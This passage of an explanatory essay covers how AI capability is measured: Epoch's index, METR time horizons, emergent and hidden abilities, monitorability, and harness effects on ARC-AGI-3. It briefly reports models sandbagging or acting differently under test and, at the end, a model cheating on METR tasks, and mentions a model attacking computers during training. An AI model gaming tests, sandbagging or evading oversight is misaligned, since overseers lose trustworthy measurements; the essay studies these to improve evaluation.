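θ is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) applies the theory to AI and gives the example of an agent with an ability of 4, which has a 50 per cent chance on an item with a difficulty of 4. On an item with a difficulty of 3, the simple formula would give it a 73 per cent chance. Fuller versions allow for guessing, and for questions that separate strong and weak test-takers more sharply than others.

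Nobody knows the models' abilities or the questions' difficulties in advance, so software estimates both by finding the values that best fit a table of results. This works only if the models vary enough in ability. If every model fails a question, the results don't show whether it is slightly or far too hard for them. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) therefore picks models from across the range of ability and gives each one up to 32 attempts at each question.

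Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method on which Epoch AI built its Capabilities Index. Google DeepMind paid for the study and some of its researchers took part. The method treats a whole benchmark as if it were one question:

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores rise as capability increases. The team fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Few models had been tested on all the same benchmarks, but there was enough overlap to compare them indirectly. If an old model and an intermediate one share a benchmark, and the intermediate one shares a harder benchmark with a new model, the method can compare the old model with the new one.

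Ho and colleagues put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The table shows what the formula predicts from these values on WinoGrande, a common-sense test they chose to set the scale, and on two invented benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Difficulty | Slope | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 0 | 1 | 83% | 93% |
| Invented, medium | 2.1 | 4 | 12% | 90% |
| Invented, hard | 3.1 | 4 | 0.2% | 14% |

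The two models are 1.05 units apart in every row, but their scores differ by 10 points on one test and 78 on another. Someone who followed only the medium benchmark would see scores jump suddenly, then level off as they approached 100 per cent. An index that combines many benchmarks avoids this illusion.

### What the index's rise means

The published index uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI now calculates it from 41 benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scored 166. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, higher than expected from extrapolating the trend before Astra.

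The rise is good evidence that the newest models do better across many benchmarks, especially hard ones. The index's zero point is arbitrary, so the rise does not mean that Fable 5.2 is 16 per cent more intelligent than GPT-5. Epoch AI's comparison with METR's time horizon is more useful. When the index began, a 5-point gain roughly matched a doubling of that horizon. If this still held, the 8-point gap between Astra and Fable 5.2 would mean a horizon about three times as long.

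Even the idea that one point is always worth the same amount is an assumption. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has truly equal intervals, and some algebra supports this. Replace *C* and *D* with *c* = e^*C* and *d* = e^*D*. The formula becomes

score = *c*^α / (*c*^α + *d*^α)

which predicts exactly the same benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, a steady climb. On the new scale, the same models improve by a factor of 1.73 every year, which is exponential growth. The benchmark scores cannot show which description is right. They support the order of the models much better than the distances between them.

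The distances also depend on technical choices. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes a change to Epoch's method that better justifies its estimates of uncertainty. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, identifies a weakness in the new version. A logistic curve reaches 100 per cent only at infinite ability, so the analyst must replace perfect scores with lower ones. In the original formula, with a slope of 4, replacing a perfect score with 99 per cent places a model 1.15 units above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.9 per cent places it 1.73 units above. The difference is about a year's progress at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated. Combining many benchmarks reduces the effect, but the strongest models are likely to have the most perfect scores.

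Some weaknesses come from the benchmarks. Developers can optimise for particular tests, and Epoch AI sees signs that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively. Ho and colleagues also note that benchmarks are often unrealistic and favour fields such as mathematics. A rising index is therefore weaker evidence of progress at hospital or factory work than of progress at exams.

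Changes in how fast the index rises may still be informative. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began growing 40 per cent faster that October. Because the two measures are built differently, their agreement makes it less likely that the acceleration is purely an artefact. But when Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one in 38 per cent of cases on average. A developer who sees such a signal should investigate it before changing her plans.

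### Task length as a measure of difficulty

METR measures difficulty in a way that doesn't depend on how models perform. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

*t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the AI model's time horizon at 50 per cent success, and the slope β sets how steeply success falls with each doubling of task length. This is an item response model with the logarithm of human working time as the difficulty.

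Suppose a model has a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6. It would succeed at 65 per cent of 2-hour tasks and 35 per cent of 8-hour ones. To find its horizon at 80 per cent success, set the expression inside σ equal to ln(0.8/0.2), which is 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the task has to be 2.31 doublings shorter than 4 hours:

240 minutes / 2^2.31 ≈ 48 minutes

Both figures describe the same model. The 48-minute figure, or one at an even stricter level, is more useful to someone who wants to hand over work without checking it, while the 4-hour figure is more useful to someone worried about an attacker who can try repeatedly.

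Real models can have a wider gap. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent and 27 minutes at 80 per cent, which implies a slope of about 0.4. The 95 per cent range for the 50 per cent figure ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which includes an 8-hour danger level.

Hours are easier to picture than index points, but they are easy to misread. A 4-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about 4 hours, and the model may finish them in minutes. It also doesn't mean that the model can do half of all 4-hour jobs, because METR's tasks come mostly from software and related fields and have clear goals and checkable results.

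The two scales broadly agree. Ho and colleagues used about 60 per cent of METR's models to relate capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, then tested the relationship on the rest. On those models, the R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for individual benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, reached 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon.

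In 2026 METR had too few hard tasks, with only 5 of the 228 in its collection likely to take a person 16 hours or more. When it tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it could say only that the model's time horizon was at least 16 hours, and it warned that its tasks could not measure longer horizons reliably. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, an evaluator needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. If those five tasks alone determined the fitted curve's position, and its slope were 0.6, solving three of them instead of two would make the horizon about two and a half times as long. In June METR gave three values for GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon and did not consider them robust.

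New tasks could raise the ceiling, but tasks that take a person weeks are expensive to write and to time. Epoch can extend its index by adding harder benchmarks, but Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest ones because so few models had done well on them. Both scales are therefore least accurate for the best models, which are the ones developers most need accurate warnings about.

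### Profiles instead of one number

A single number works best when systems differ mainly in overall strength, but the leading models now also differ in what they are good at. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee compares Astra, which scored 166 overall, with Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 164. Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on the software version. A developer who chose a programming assistant by overall score would pick the model that was weaker at software engineering.

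Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in earlier models. Claude models did better than their formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did the opposite. In a separate analysis, Greg Burnham of Epoch found that two numbers explained most of the variation in scores. One was roughly general capability, and the other was what he called "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

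A single scale is even harder to defend when it covers humans as well as models. Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so no single difficulty value suits both. A LessWrong post on a four-axis version of the index therefore gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one.

Axes found by statistics can be hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, instead define the dimensions beforehand. Their method, ADeLe, rates each question on 18 scales of demand, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge it requires. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A question's difficulty then no longer depends on which models attempted it, although it does depend on whether the ratings are sound.

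Suppose one system has abilities of 5 in reasoning and 2 in reading images, and another has 3.5 in both, so their averages are equal. On a task that demands level 3 in each, such as checking a wiring diagram for faults, the first system will probably fail because it misreads the diagram, and the second will probably succeed. The first system's developer can also see from the separate scores that it needs to get better at reading images. Carro and colleagues point out that a single quality number is easy to act on, but that knowing when and why a model fails often matters more.

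Other researchers take their dimensions from the psychology of human intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by comparing systems with a well-educated adult on ten abilities, including reasoning, memory and speed. Each ability counts for 10 per cent of the total. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent, but both scored zero for storing long-term memories. The separate scores are more informative than the total, since a system could reach 90 per cent and still remember nothing from one day to the next. Google DeepMind's 2026 framework for measuring progress towards AGI also assesses cognitive abilities separately, and compares systems with the range of human performance on each.

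Profiles are also useful for systems that can't sensibly take the same test. In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) consider a swarm of firefighting drones and a neural network that diagnoses disease from images. They define awareness as the ability to take in, store and use information for a goal. Each system can be strong on one dimension of awareness and almost incapable on another, so the question of which is more aware overall may have no useful answer. The same argument applies to intelligence.

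Ability profiles often don't produce a ranking. If one model is better at planning and another at chemistry, someone has to judge which ability matters more, and that depends on the decision the ranking will inform. For a biological weapons threshold, chemistry and laboratory skills should count heavily and poetry not at all. A developer concerned about a specific danger should therefore set her threshold on the relevant abilities. An overall index is more useful for detecting that general progress has sped up and that the specific tests should be rerun.

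### Does a general factor mean general intelligence?

Models that are good at mathematics tend to be good at programming, law exams and most other things that researchers test. Psychologists find the same pattern in people, and call the shared part of the scores the *g* factor. The pattern is strong in AI. Ho and colleagues' single capability number predicted scores with an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 results.

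On one view, this is about as much evidence of general intelligence as one could expect. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as a very general ability that affects many kinds of performance, which implies that one can estimate it by measuring many kinds. If the estimate also predicts results on tests that were not used to produce it, as the index did for METR's tasks, it measures something that is not specific to any single test. The ability can be real even if nobody knows how it works inside the system.

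Chollet accepts that the correlations are real but thinks they are general only within the range of tasks tested. He compares intelligence with physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and climb well, so a set of sports tests would yield a general factor of fitness, but being fit would not help anyone survive on the surface of Venus. Likewise, human intelligence tests contain only tasks that humans can do, and AI benchmarks contain mostly tasks that developers care about and can score. A factor drawn from these results is weak evidence about untested abilities.

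A general factor can also appear without any shared ability. Suppose mathematics, programming and translation were separate skills, each of which improved only with its own training data. Companies with larger budgets would buy more data for all three, so the three scores would rise and fall together across their models. A statistician would find a strong general factor, but it would measure budget. Training practices that developers share could have the same effect. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained old and new models on the same task-relevant data, the newer models' lead on two different benchmarks almost disappeared.

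The general factor also depends on which models are compared. The 179 models in Ho and colleagues' data range from weak to very strong, so almost any test will put them in a similar order. The differences among the leaders are much smaller, and Astra and Fable 5.1 swap places depending on the subject. The general factor is therefore more useful for explaining why GPT-5 beats GPT-4 than for choosing among this year's best models.

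A developer can use the index to decide when to test a model or how carefully to guard it without settling this dispute, as long as the index keeps predicting the results she cares about. Researchers could test whether the skills share an underlying ability by training some copies of one model further on mathematics alone. If programming and planning also improved, that would be evidence of a shared ability. If only mathematics improved, the correlation would more likely come from developers improving all the skills at once.

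## Can new abilities be predicted, or caught as they appear?

An alert level set below a danger level protects people only if a test finds the model between the two. If an ability appears suddenly, a model can fail a dangerous task in one test and succeed in the next without ever scoring in that range. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and how much of the suddenness comes from how they score the tests.

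A developer who fails to predict a new ability can still defend against it by noticing it early, and methods that fail at prediction can help her do that. If she predicts the ability before training the model, she can have safeguards ready. If she misses it then but notices it at the first checkpoint that has it, the model is still inside the company and she can stop or restrict it. If she finds it only months after release, users have had it all that time.

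### Sudden scores and strict marking

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. They collected dozens of examples. In one, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then jumped far above guessing at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump, but only at 68 billion parameters, so the size at which an ability appears depends on the model as well as the task.

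Such jumps can mislead designers into redesigning a model that only needs to be larger and trained with more computation. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat guessing without any such change, at 540 billion parameters and with about eight times GPT-3's training computation.

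In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that these abilities might be a mirage. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, summarises their argument that scores on strict measures such as exact-match accuracy jump, while the probability of each correct token rises smoothly on the same tasks.

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, a model with accuracy *p* per token gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

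| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Raising accuracy per token from 80 to 95 per cent adds 49 percentage points to the score. The effect is greater for longer answers. With 100 tokens, raising accuracy per token from 95 to 99 per cent raises the score from 0.6 to 37 per cent.

Small tests also miss the start of the rise. A model that gets half the tokens right will produce about one fully correct ten-token answer in 1,000. On a 200-question test, it will score zero about four times in five, and its developer then couldn't distinguish it from a model that knew nothing.

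Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the reply. On six of their tasks, they found that small models became better at predicting the correct answers while their scores stayed near chance. They also warned that exact-match scoring can make gradual progress look like a jump.

Even if the reply is right about a task, the jump can still matter. A program with one wrong token may not run, and a ten-step attack fails if any step fails. Only complete successes affect the person who uses the program or defends against the attack, and their rate does rise quickly. The smoother measure gives the developer some warning of that rise.

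### What strict marking leaves unexplained

Wei and colleagues also found jumps on multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single letter and there are no errors to multiply. Strict marking could still partly explain these jumps, because a model gets no credit until the right letter becomes its most probable answer. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* by measuring the probability of the correct answer on MMLU and CommonsenseQA. That probability also stayed flat at first and then rose.

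Schaeffer's team did not claim to have explained every case either. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) report in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that 8 per cent of the BIG-Bench tasks with the most pronounced jumps stayed abrupt in the Schaeffer team's analysis. They offer a different explanation, based on chance differences between training runs. Studies of scale usually train one model at each size. If some runs learn an ability and others don't, a jump between two sizes may only mean that the larger model's run happened to learn it.

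To test this, they trained small transformers to add numbers up to 35 digits long, then tested them at 40 digits. They trained 200 models at each size, differing only in random seed. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, models that could handle the longer sums and models that mostly could not. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

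There was also a real threshold. When the team varied only the number of layers, no model with fewer than three learned to handle the longer sums. But three layers was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so someone who trained one model at each size would probably have put the threshold too high.

Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with a smoother measure, each model's loss on the worst-predicted token of an answer, and the models still fell into two clusters.

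Training a real language model hundreds of times would be too expensive, so the team took an existing model, Qwen2.5, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and trained it further on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. With 10 per cent MMLU questions, the versions with 0.5 billion parameters split into a group that scored near zero and a group that scored at least 25 per cent, the level of guessing. All the versions with 1.5 billion parameters scored around that level or above it. The training runs were not independent, because every version began with most of the same parameters. The split was also mainly between models that had learned to give a valid answer letter, a much simpler ability than knowing the answers, and models that had not.

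Repeating small training runs can show a developer that an ability is becoming gradually more likely with size, even if it seems to appear suddenly. Suppose the chance that a run learns some ability is 10 per cent at the smallest size, and 30, 70 and 95 per cent at the next three. If she trains one model at each size, the most likely result is two failures followed by two successes, which looks like a jump. With ten models at each size, she would probably see the gradual rise, and she would have a 65 per cent chance of seeing the ability at least once at the smallest size. She will still train the large model only once, so she can at best forecast the probability that it learns the ability.

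### What changes inside the model

Chance also affects when an ability appears. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published 154 checkpoints from each training run. They used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each.

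In one task, the model saw a string, then the same string without its last token, and had to supply the missing token. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this. All ten models with 160 million parameters learned it, as did all ten with 410 million, but at widely different points in training. Larger models learned it earlier on average. In a typical run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. This measure has no threshold for success, so strict scoring cannot have caused the jump.

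The team looked for the cause in the model's attention heads, which determine how much weight each earlier token gets when the model predicts the next one. Before the jump, two of the important heads spread their weight almost evenly over the text. Afterwards, one concentrated on the previous token and the other on the token to be copied. The model needed both patterns to complete the string.

To test whether the patterns mattered, Baherwani and colleagues gave the same text to the checkpoints just before and just after the jump. In a form of patching, they forced a head in the earlier checkpoint to use the attention pattern of the corresponding head in the later one. They patched heads one at a time, then patched together the 16 that had most raised the probability of the correct token. The earlier checkpoint had failed the task on its own, but with these patches it recovered most of the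 missing performance.

It worked the same way on three other tasks: finishing a word that had appeared earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people a sentence refers to. In the last task, an important attention head put much of its weight on "John" before the jump and most of it on "Mary", the right answer, afterwards.

Some improvement was guaranteed, because the team chose the heads by their effect on the same text they then patched. But the choice was not arbitrary, because the sets of important heads overlapped nearly five times as much as random sets would have when the team repeated the search with different strings in the 410-million-parameter models.

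A separate experiment on artificial data gives stronger evidence that attention is the obstacle. Researchers trained small transformers to predict how rows of coloured cells would change, when each cell's next colour depended only on its own colour and those of its neighbours. With rows of 512 cells, the models made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the relevant cells, the models began to learn after about 100 steps, so the calculation itself was easy once attention was on the right cells.

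A model's abilities can arrive suddenly while its overall loss falls smoothly. Baherwani and colleagues favour an explanation proposed by Eric Michaud and others, in which the loss is an average over a great many small skills, each learned abruptly at its own time. Suppose one skill affects one token in a million, and the model's probability for that token rises from 1 to 90 per cent. The loss on that token falls by ln 90, or about 4.5, but the average loss falls by only 0.0000045, which is too little for anyone watching the average to notice.

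The finding may not extend to large benchmarks or complicated skills. The researchers mostly tested one piece of text per task, and they report that different texts for the same task showed the jump at different times. The score on a benchmark with hundreds of questions would therefore rise more gradually than performance on any single question. The models are also small and the abilities elementary. A complicated skill such as breaking into a network might improve bit by bit as its parts arrive, or be useless until the last part is in place, and experiments on copying strings don't show which.

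Patching cannot predict an ability either, because it uses the patterns from a checkpoint that already has the ability. But it does suggest that a model without an ability can be very close to acquiring it, which a failed test would not show.

### Abilities that ordinary prompts miss

Testing every checkpoint will not catch a new ability promptly if the test uses the wrong prompts. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, using small image-generating models. They trained the models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones, which the models had never seen. To succeed, a model had to learn to change size and colour separately.

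With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs produced small blue circles almost perfectly after about 8,000 steps, and the others never did. Two less common methods worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps. One was to ask for a stronger blue than the training data contained, and the other was to add or subtract the model's internal representation of a concept such as blue.

Neither method worked before about 6,000 steps, and both began working at about the same time for every seed. This suggests that the models had changed by then in a way that ordinary prompts could not show, though the methods may have supplied part of the ability rather than only revealing it.

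The delay between a model gaining an ability and ordinary prompts revealing it can be much longer. Park and colleagues also trained a model on photographs of celebrities that included no women wearing hats. Intervening on the model's internal representations reliably produced images of women wearing hats from roughly 500,000 training steps, but ordinary prompts never did so reliably within 2 million steps. In another experiment, the team hid the colour word in half the training prompts for one kind of shape. Ordinary prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps, while exaggerated prompts succeeded completely after about 1,000.

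Most of these results come from tiny pictures of coloured shapes, and the team says further work is needed on real data. The 2,000-step delay therefore can't be used to estimate how long an ability might stay hidden in a large language model. But abilities have also gone undetected in larger models. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, showed most of its ability on CyberSecEval 2 only when researchers changed the harness.

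In Park and colleagues' main experiment, testing more often with ordinary prompts would not have shortened the delay. A developer who wants to notice abilities early has to work on eliciting them at intermediate checkpoints as well as in the finished model. She could run simple tests on every checkpoint and try harder to elicit abilities from a few, including some that appear to have failed completely.

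If a developer discovers an ability late, she can still use saved checkpoints to find out when it appeared. Baherwani and colleagues searched the 154 checkpoints of each run by testing one in the middle, then the middle of whichever half contained the change, and so on, which takes at most eight tests. The method assumes that a model keeps an ability once it has learned it, and they checked that this held for their tasks. The developer could then look at what the model was learning at the time, and work out which of her earlier tests should have caught the ability and why they didn't.

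### How much warning can a developer get?

Researchers have tried several ways to predict an ability before any model shows it in ordinary tests. The distances in the table are multiples of training computation, so "4 times" means the method predicted when an ability would appear from models trained with a quarter of the computation.

| Method | How far ahead it has worked | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
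| Use a smoother metric and extend the curve | About 1,000 times, once smaller models had begun to succeed | Some abilities stay abrupt under smooth metrics |
| Find the loss at which the ability appears | As far as the developer can predict the loss | Someone must already have seen the ability appear, and the level changes with the training data |
| Fine-tune smaller models on the task | 1.9 to 4.3 times, before smaller models succeeded unaided | The developer must know which ability to look for and have examples of it |

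The figure for smoother metrics comes from OpenAI's work on GPT-4, which Snell and colleagues contrast with their own. The figure is impressive, but it concerns abilities that had already begun to appear. Lourie, Hu and Cho looked at 46 tasks and found that many scores don't follow a curve that anyone could extend.

The loss-based method works because models trained on the same data tend to have similar abilities when their loss is equal. Snell and colleagues confirmed this with OpenLLaMA, open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Checkpoints of different sizes with the same loss got similar scores, although with ordinary prompts only the two larger sizes reached a loss low enough to do clearly better than guessing. A developer who knows the loss at which an ability appears can use a scaling law to predict when the next model will reach it. But nobody knows that loss for a dangerous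 ability that no model has yet shown. It can also change with the training data. The second version of OpenLLaMA, trained on different data, began to succeed on MMLU at a higher loss than the first, even when the team measured both on the same text.

Fine-tuning is the most direct attempt to deal with abilities that have not appeared. Snell and colleagues found that a model trained further on examples of a task begins to succeed at a higher loss, which means at an earlier stage of its original training. They describe the score as

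score = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*

*L* is the model's loss, *B* is the score from guessing and *A* is how fast the score rises once it starts to. *E* is the loss at which the ability appears. It depends on *D*, the number of examples used for fine-tuning:

*E*(*D*) = *k*(log *D*)ᵅ + *C*

The team measures *E* for several amounts of fine-tuning data and fits the constants *k*, α and *C* to the results. It then extends the curve down to the few solved examples that an ordinary prompt might contain.

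Suppose, as an invented example, that α is 1 and that an ability appears at a loss of 2.2 after fine-tuning on 8,192 examples, at 2.1 with 1,024 examples and at 2.0 with 128. Each time the developer divides the data by eight, the required loss falls by 0.1. Two more steps bring her to 2 examples and a loss of 1.8. If her current models have a loss of 2.0, she can expect the ability to appear without fine-tuning when a future model reaches 1.8, and use her scaling law to estimate how much computation that will take.

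Using only the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, Snell and colleagues predicted where the larger models would begin to succeed on four benchmarks. Their earliest successful predictions came 4.3 times ahead on MMLU, 3.9 times on GSM8K, 2.3 times on CoLA (a test of grammar), and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA. On GSM8K, one prediction made between two successful ones narrowly failed.

They counted a prediction as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true loss, but a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in model size. In their most ambitious example, they predicted when Llama 2 models would begin to solve the hard programming problems in the APPS benchmark. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16 per cent of them. From fine-tuning, they estimated that the ability would appear at a loss about 0.15 lower. Reaching that loss would take about 325 billion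 parameters, more than four times as many, with a plausible range of 250 to 500 billion. The team had no larger Llama 2 model to check the prediction.

Predicting abilities up to about a fourfold increase in compute is useful, but that range is short. METR's template calls for a full evaluation whenever effective compute grows fourfold, so even the best of these predictions reaches only about as far as the next evaluation. If a developer's next model uses ten times the compute of the last, an ability could appear partway through training without having been predicted from the earlier model.

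Recent results from Zhao and colleagues imply that a prediction based on a single training run may partly reflect chance variation in that run, and Snell and colleagues relied mainly on checkpoints from one run. A prediction should therefore include the probability that the ability arrives early or not at all. In another recent paper, *Hinted Scaling Laws*, hints gave useful predictions without fine-tuning. This could be safer for predicting dangerous abilities, because fine-tuning a model on a task such as making weapons improves its ability to do that task.

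Snell and colleagues also doubt that fine-tuning works as well for agents, which have to combine many skills. They do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up the learning of an ability or only brings out one the model already has. In the second case, a small model that succeeds after fine-tuning is already a security concern, since someone who stole its weights could fine-tune it too.

### Is advanced AI unmonitorable?

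The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks these difficulties are permanent. In *On monitorability of AI* (2024), he argues that monitoring cannot predict some of advanced AI's abilities before they appear. He defines monitorability as the ability to predict, for any input, which advanced capabilities a system might show, early enough to intervene. By this definition, a developer who notices an ability only as it appears has not successfully monitored the system.

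He gives more than a dozen reasons, which vary widely in strength. His analogy with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, for example, adds little, because developers can test a copy of a model without disturbing the original. Three of his premises are much stronger: that emergent abilities cannot be predicted, that nobody can look for an ability they haven't thought of, and that systems gain new skills after release.

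Yampolskiy goes too far when he writes that emergent properties "cannot be pre-detected" by definition. Snell and colleagues predicted four of them, though only a short way ahead, on tasks where the smaller models did little or no better than guessing. Zhao and colleagues' results support a weaker version of his premise, since two runs with the same design and data can end with different abilities. But a developer doesn't need certainty to add safeguards. In the earlier example, they were worth adding at a 5 per cent chance of danger, so knowing that 30 per cent of similar runs learn a dangerous ability is enough to justify them.

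The premise about unknown abilities is better supported. Yampolskiy accepts that smaller models may already contain the beginnings of an ability, as Schaeffer's team argued, but points out that this doesn't help if nobody tests for it. Every early-warning method in the table has this weakness, because a developer can't choose a smoother metric, find a loss level or collect fine-tuning examples for an ability she hasn't thought of. Park and colleagues' results add to the problem, because even someone who tests for the right ability can get a misleading failure.

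Still, developers can reduce the number of abilities that surprise them. Yampolskiy himself recommends tools that search across many prompts for new capabilities, and tests by people who try to make a system misbehave. Users' sessions can reveal more abilities after release. These methods don't guarantee that a developer will find everything, so his conclusion is right if monitoring means predicting every ability. Few safety measures in any field would meet that standard.

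His point about skills gained after release is partly true of present models. A released model's parameters usually stay fixed unless its developer trains it further, but users give it new tools, and other developers build better harnesses. The results of tests done before release therefore go out of date, which is another reason to retest whenever the tools change. A system that kept learning from its users would be harder to monitor, because its developer would need to test it continually and could no longer assume that everyone was using the same model.

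Yampolskiy also argues that by the time a new ability emerges, it may be too late to prepare. That depends on how the ability could cause harm. If the only danger is that users might misuse it after release, noticing it promptly is enough. But if a model could attack other computers during training, the attack itself might be the first sign of the ability, so the developer has to isolate the training systems before the run begins, even if the ability is still some way off according to every forecast.

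## Why can the same system look weaker or stronger than it is?

A developer can test for the right ability at the right checkpoint and still misjudge how capable the model is. The software around the model, the scoring rules and the testers' effort can each change a result severalfold. Leaked test questions also raise scores, which distorts comparisons of training data as well. Sometimes the model itself distorts the result by behaving differently when it recognises a test or by deliberately doing badly.

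### Two scores on one day

ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's puzzles, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and how to win, and a model's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for the same model, 62.7 per cent with the organisation's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with its Provider Adapter.

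The two setups differed mainly in what the model retained from earlier turns. Under the Standard harness, it kept only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter also kept the model's hidden reasoning, and summarised the history when it grew too long (compaction).

Suppose a door in a game opens only after the player touches a blue tile twice. The model works this out on turn 10, after a long chain of thought, but writes down only that it touched the tile. If the harness then discards the reasoning, the model has to work out the rule again on turn 11.

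OpenAI had noticed the problem that summer, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and Sol produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed the same pattern.

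| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, which are 37 points apart, come from different rows of the table. At high effort under both harnesses, the gap is 45 points. The effect of reasoning effort also depended heavily on the harness. Going from low to maximum effort added 45 points under the Standard harness but less than 1 under the Provider Adapter, partly because scores near 100 per cent have almost no room to rise. Runs with the Provider Adapter also cost 34 to 60 per cent less than Standard harness runs at the same effort.

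ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure what a model can do with the memory features its developer built. If a capability is what a model would reliably succeed at under some set of conditions, the higher score is the better estimate of Astra's ability at these games. A developer worried about a dangerous ability should also use the higher score, since attackers can choose their own harness.

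Using the same harness for every model isn't perfectly fair either. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so they may lose more than others when a harness removes it. But the lower score is still the right one to compare with other models' scores from the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also made, between Astra's 99.9 per cent and Sol's 7.8 per cent. The two scores came from different harnesses. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored about eight times as high as Sol, which is a large improvement, but the mixed comparison made it look like nearly thirteen times.

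ARC Prize also tried a third harness, which let Astra write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes and another to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no such help. The result is therefore a poor comparison with humans, but it is the relevant measure of what an agent could do on a real computer, where it could also write programs.

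### When a model breaks the rules

Scoring rules can change a result more than a harness can. METR's June 2026 estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 50 per cent success depended on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated.

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, by discarding those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
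| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

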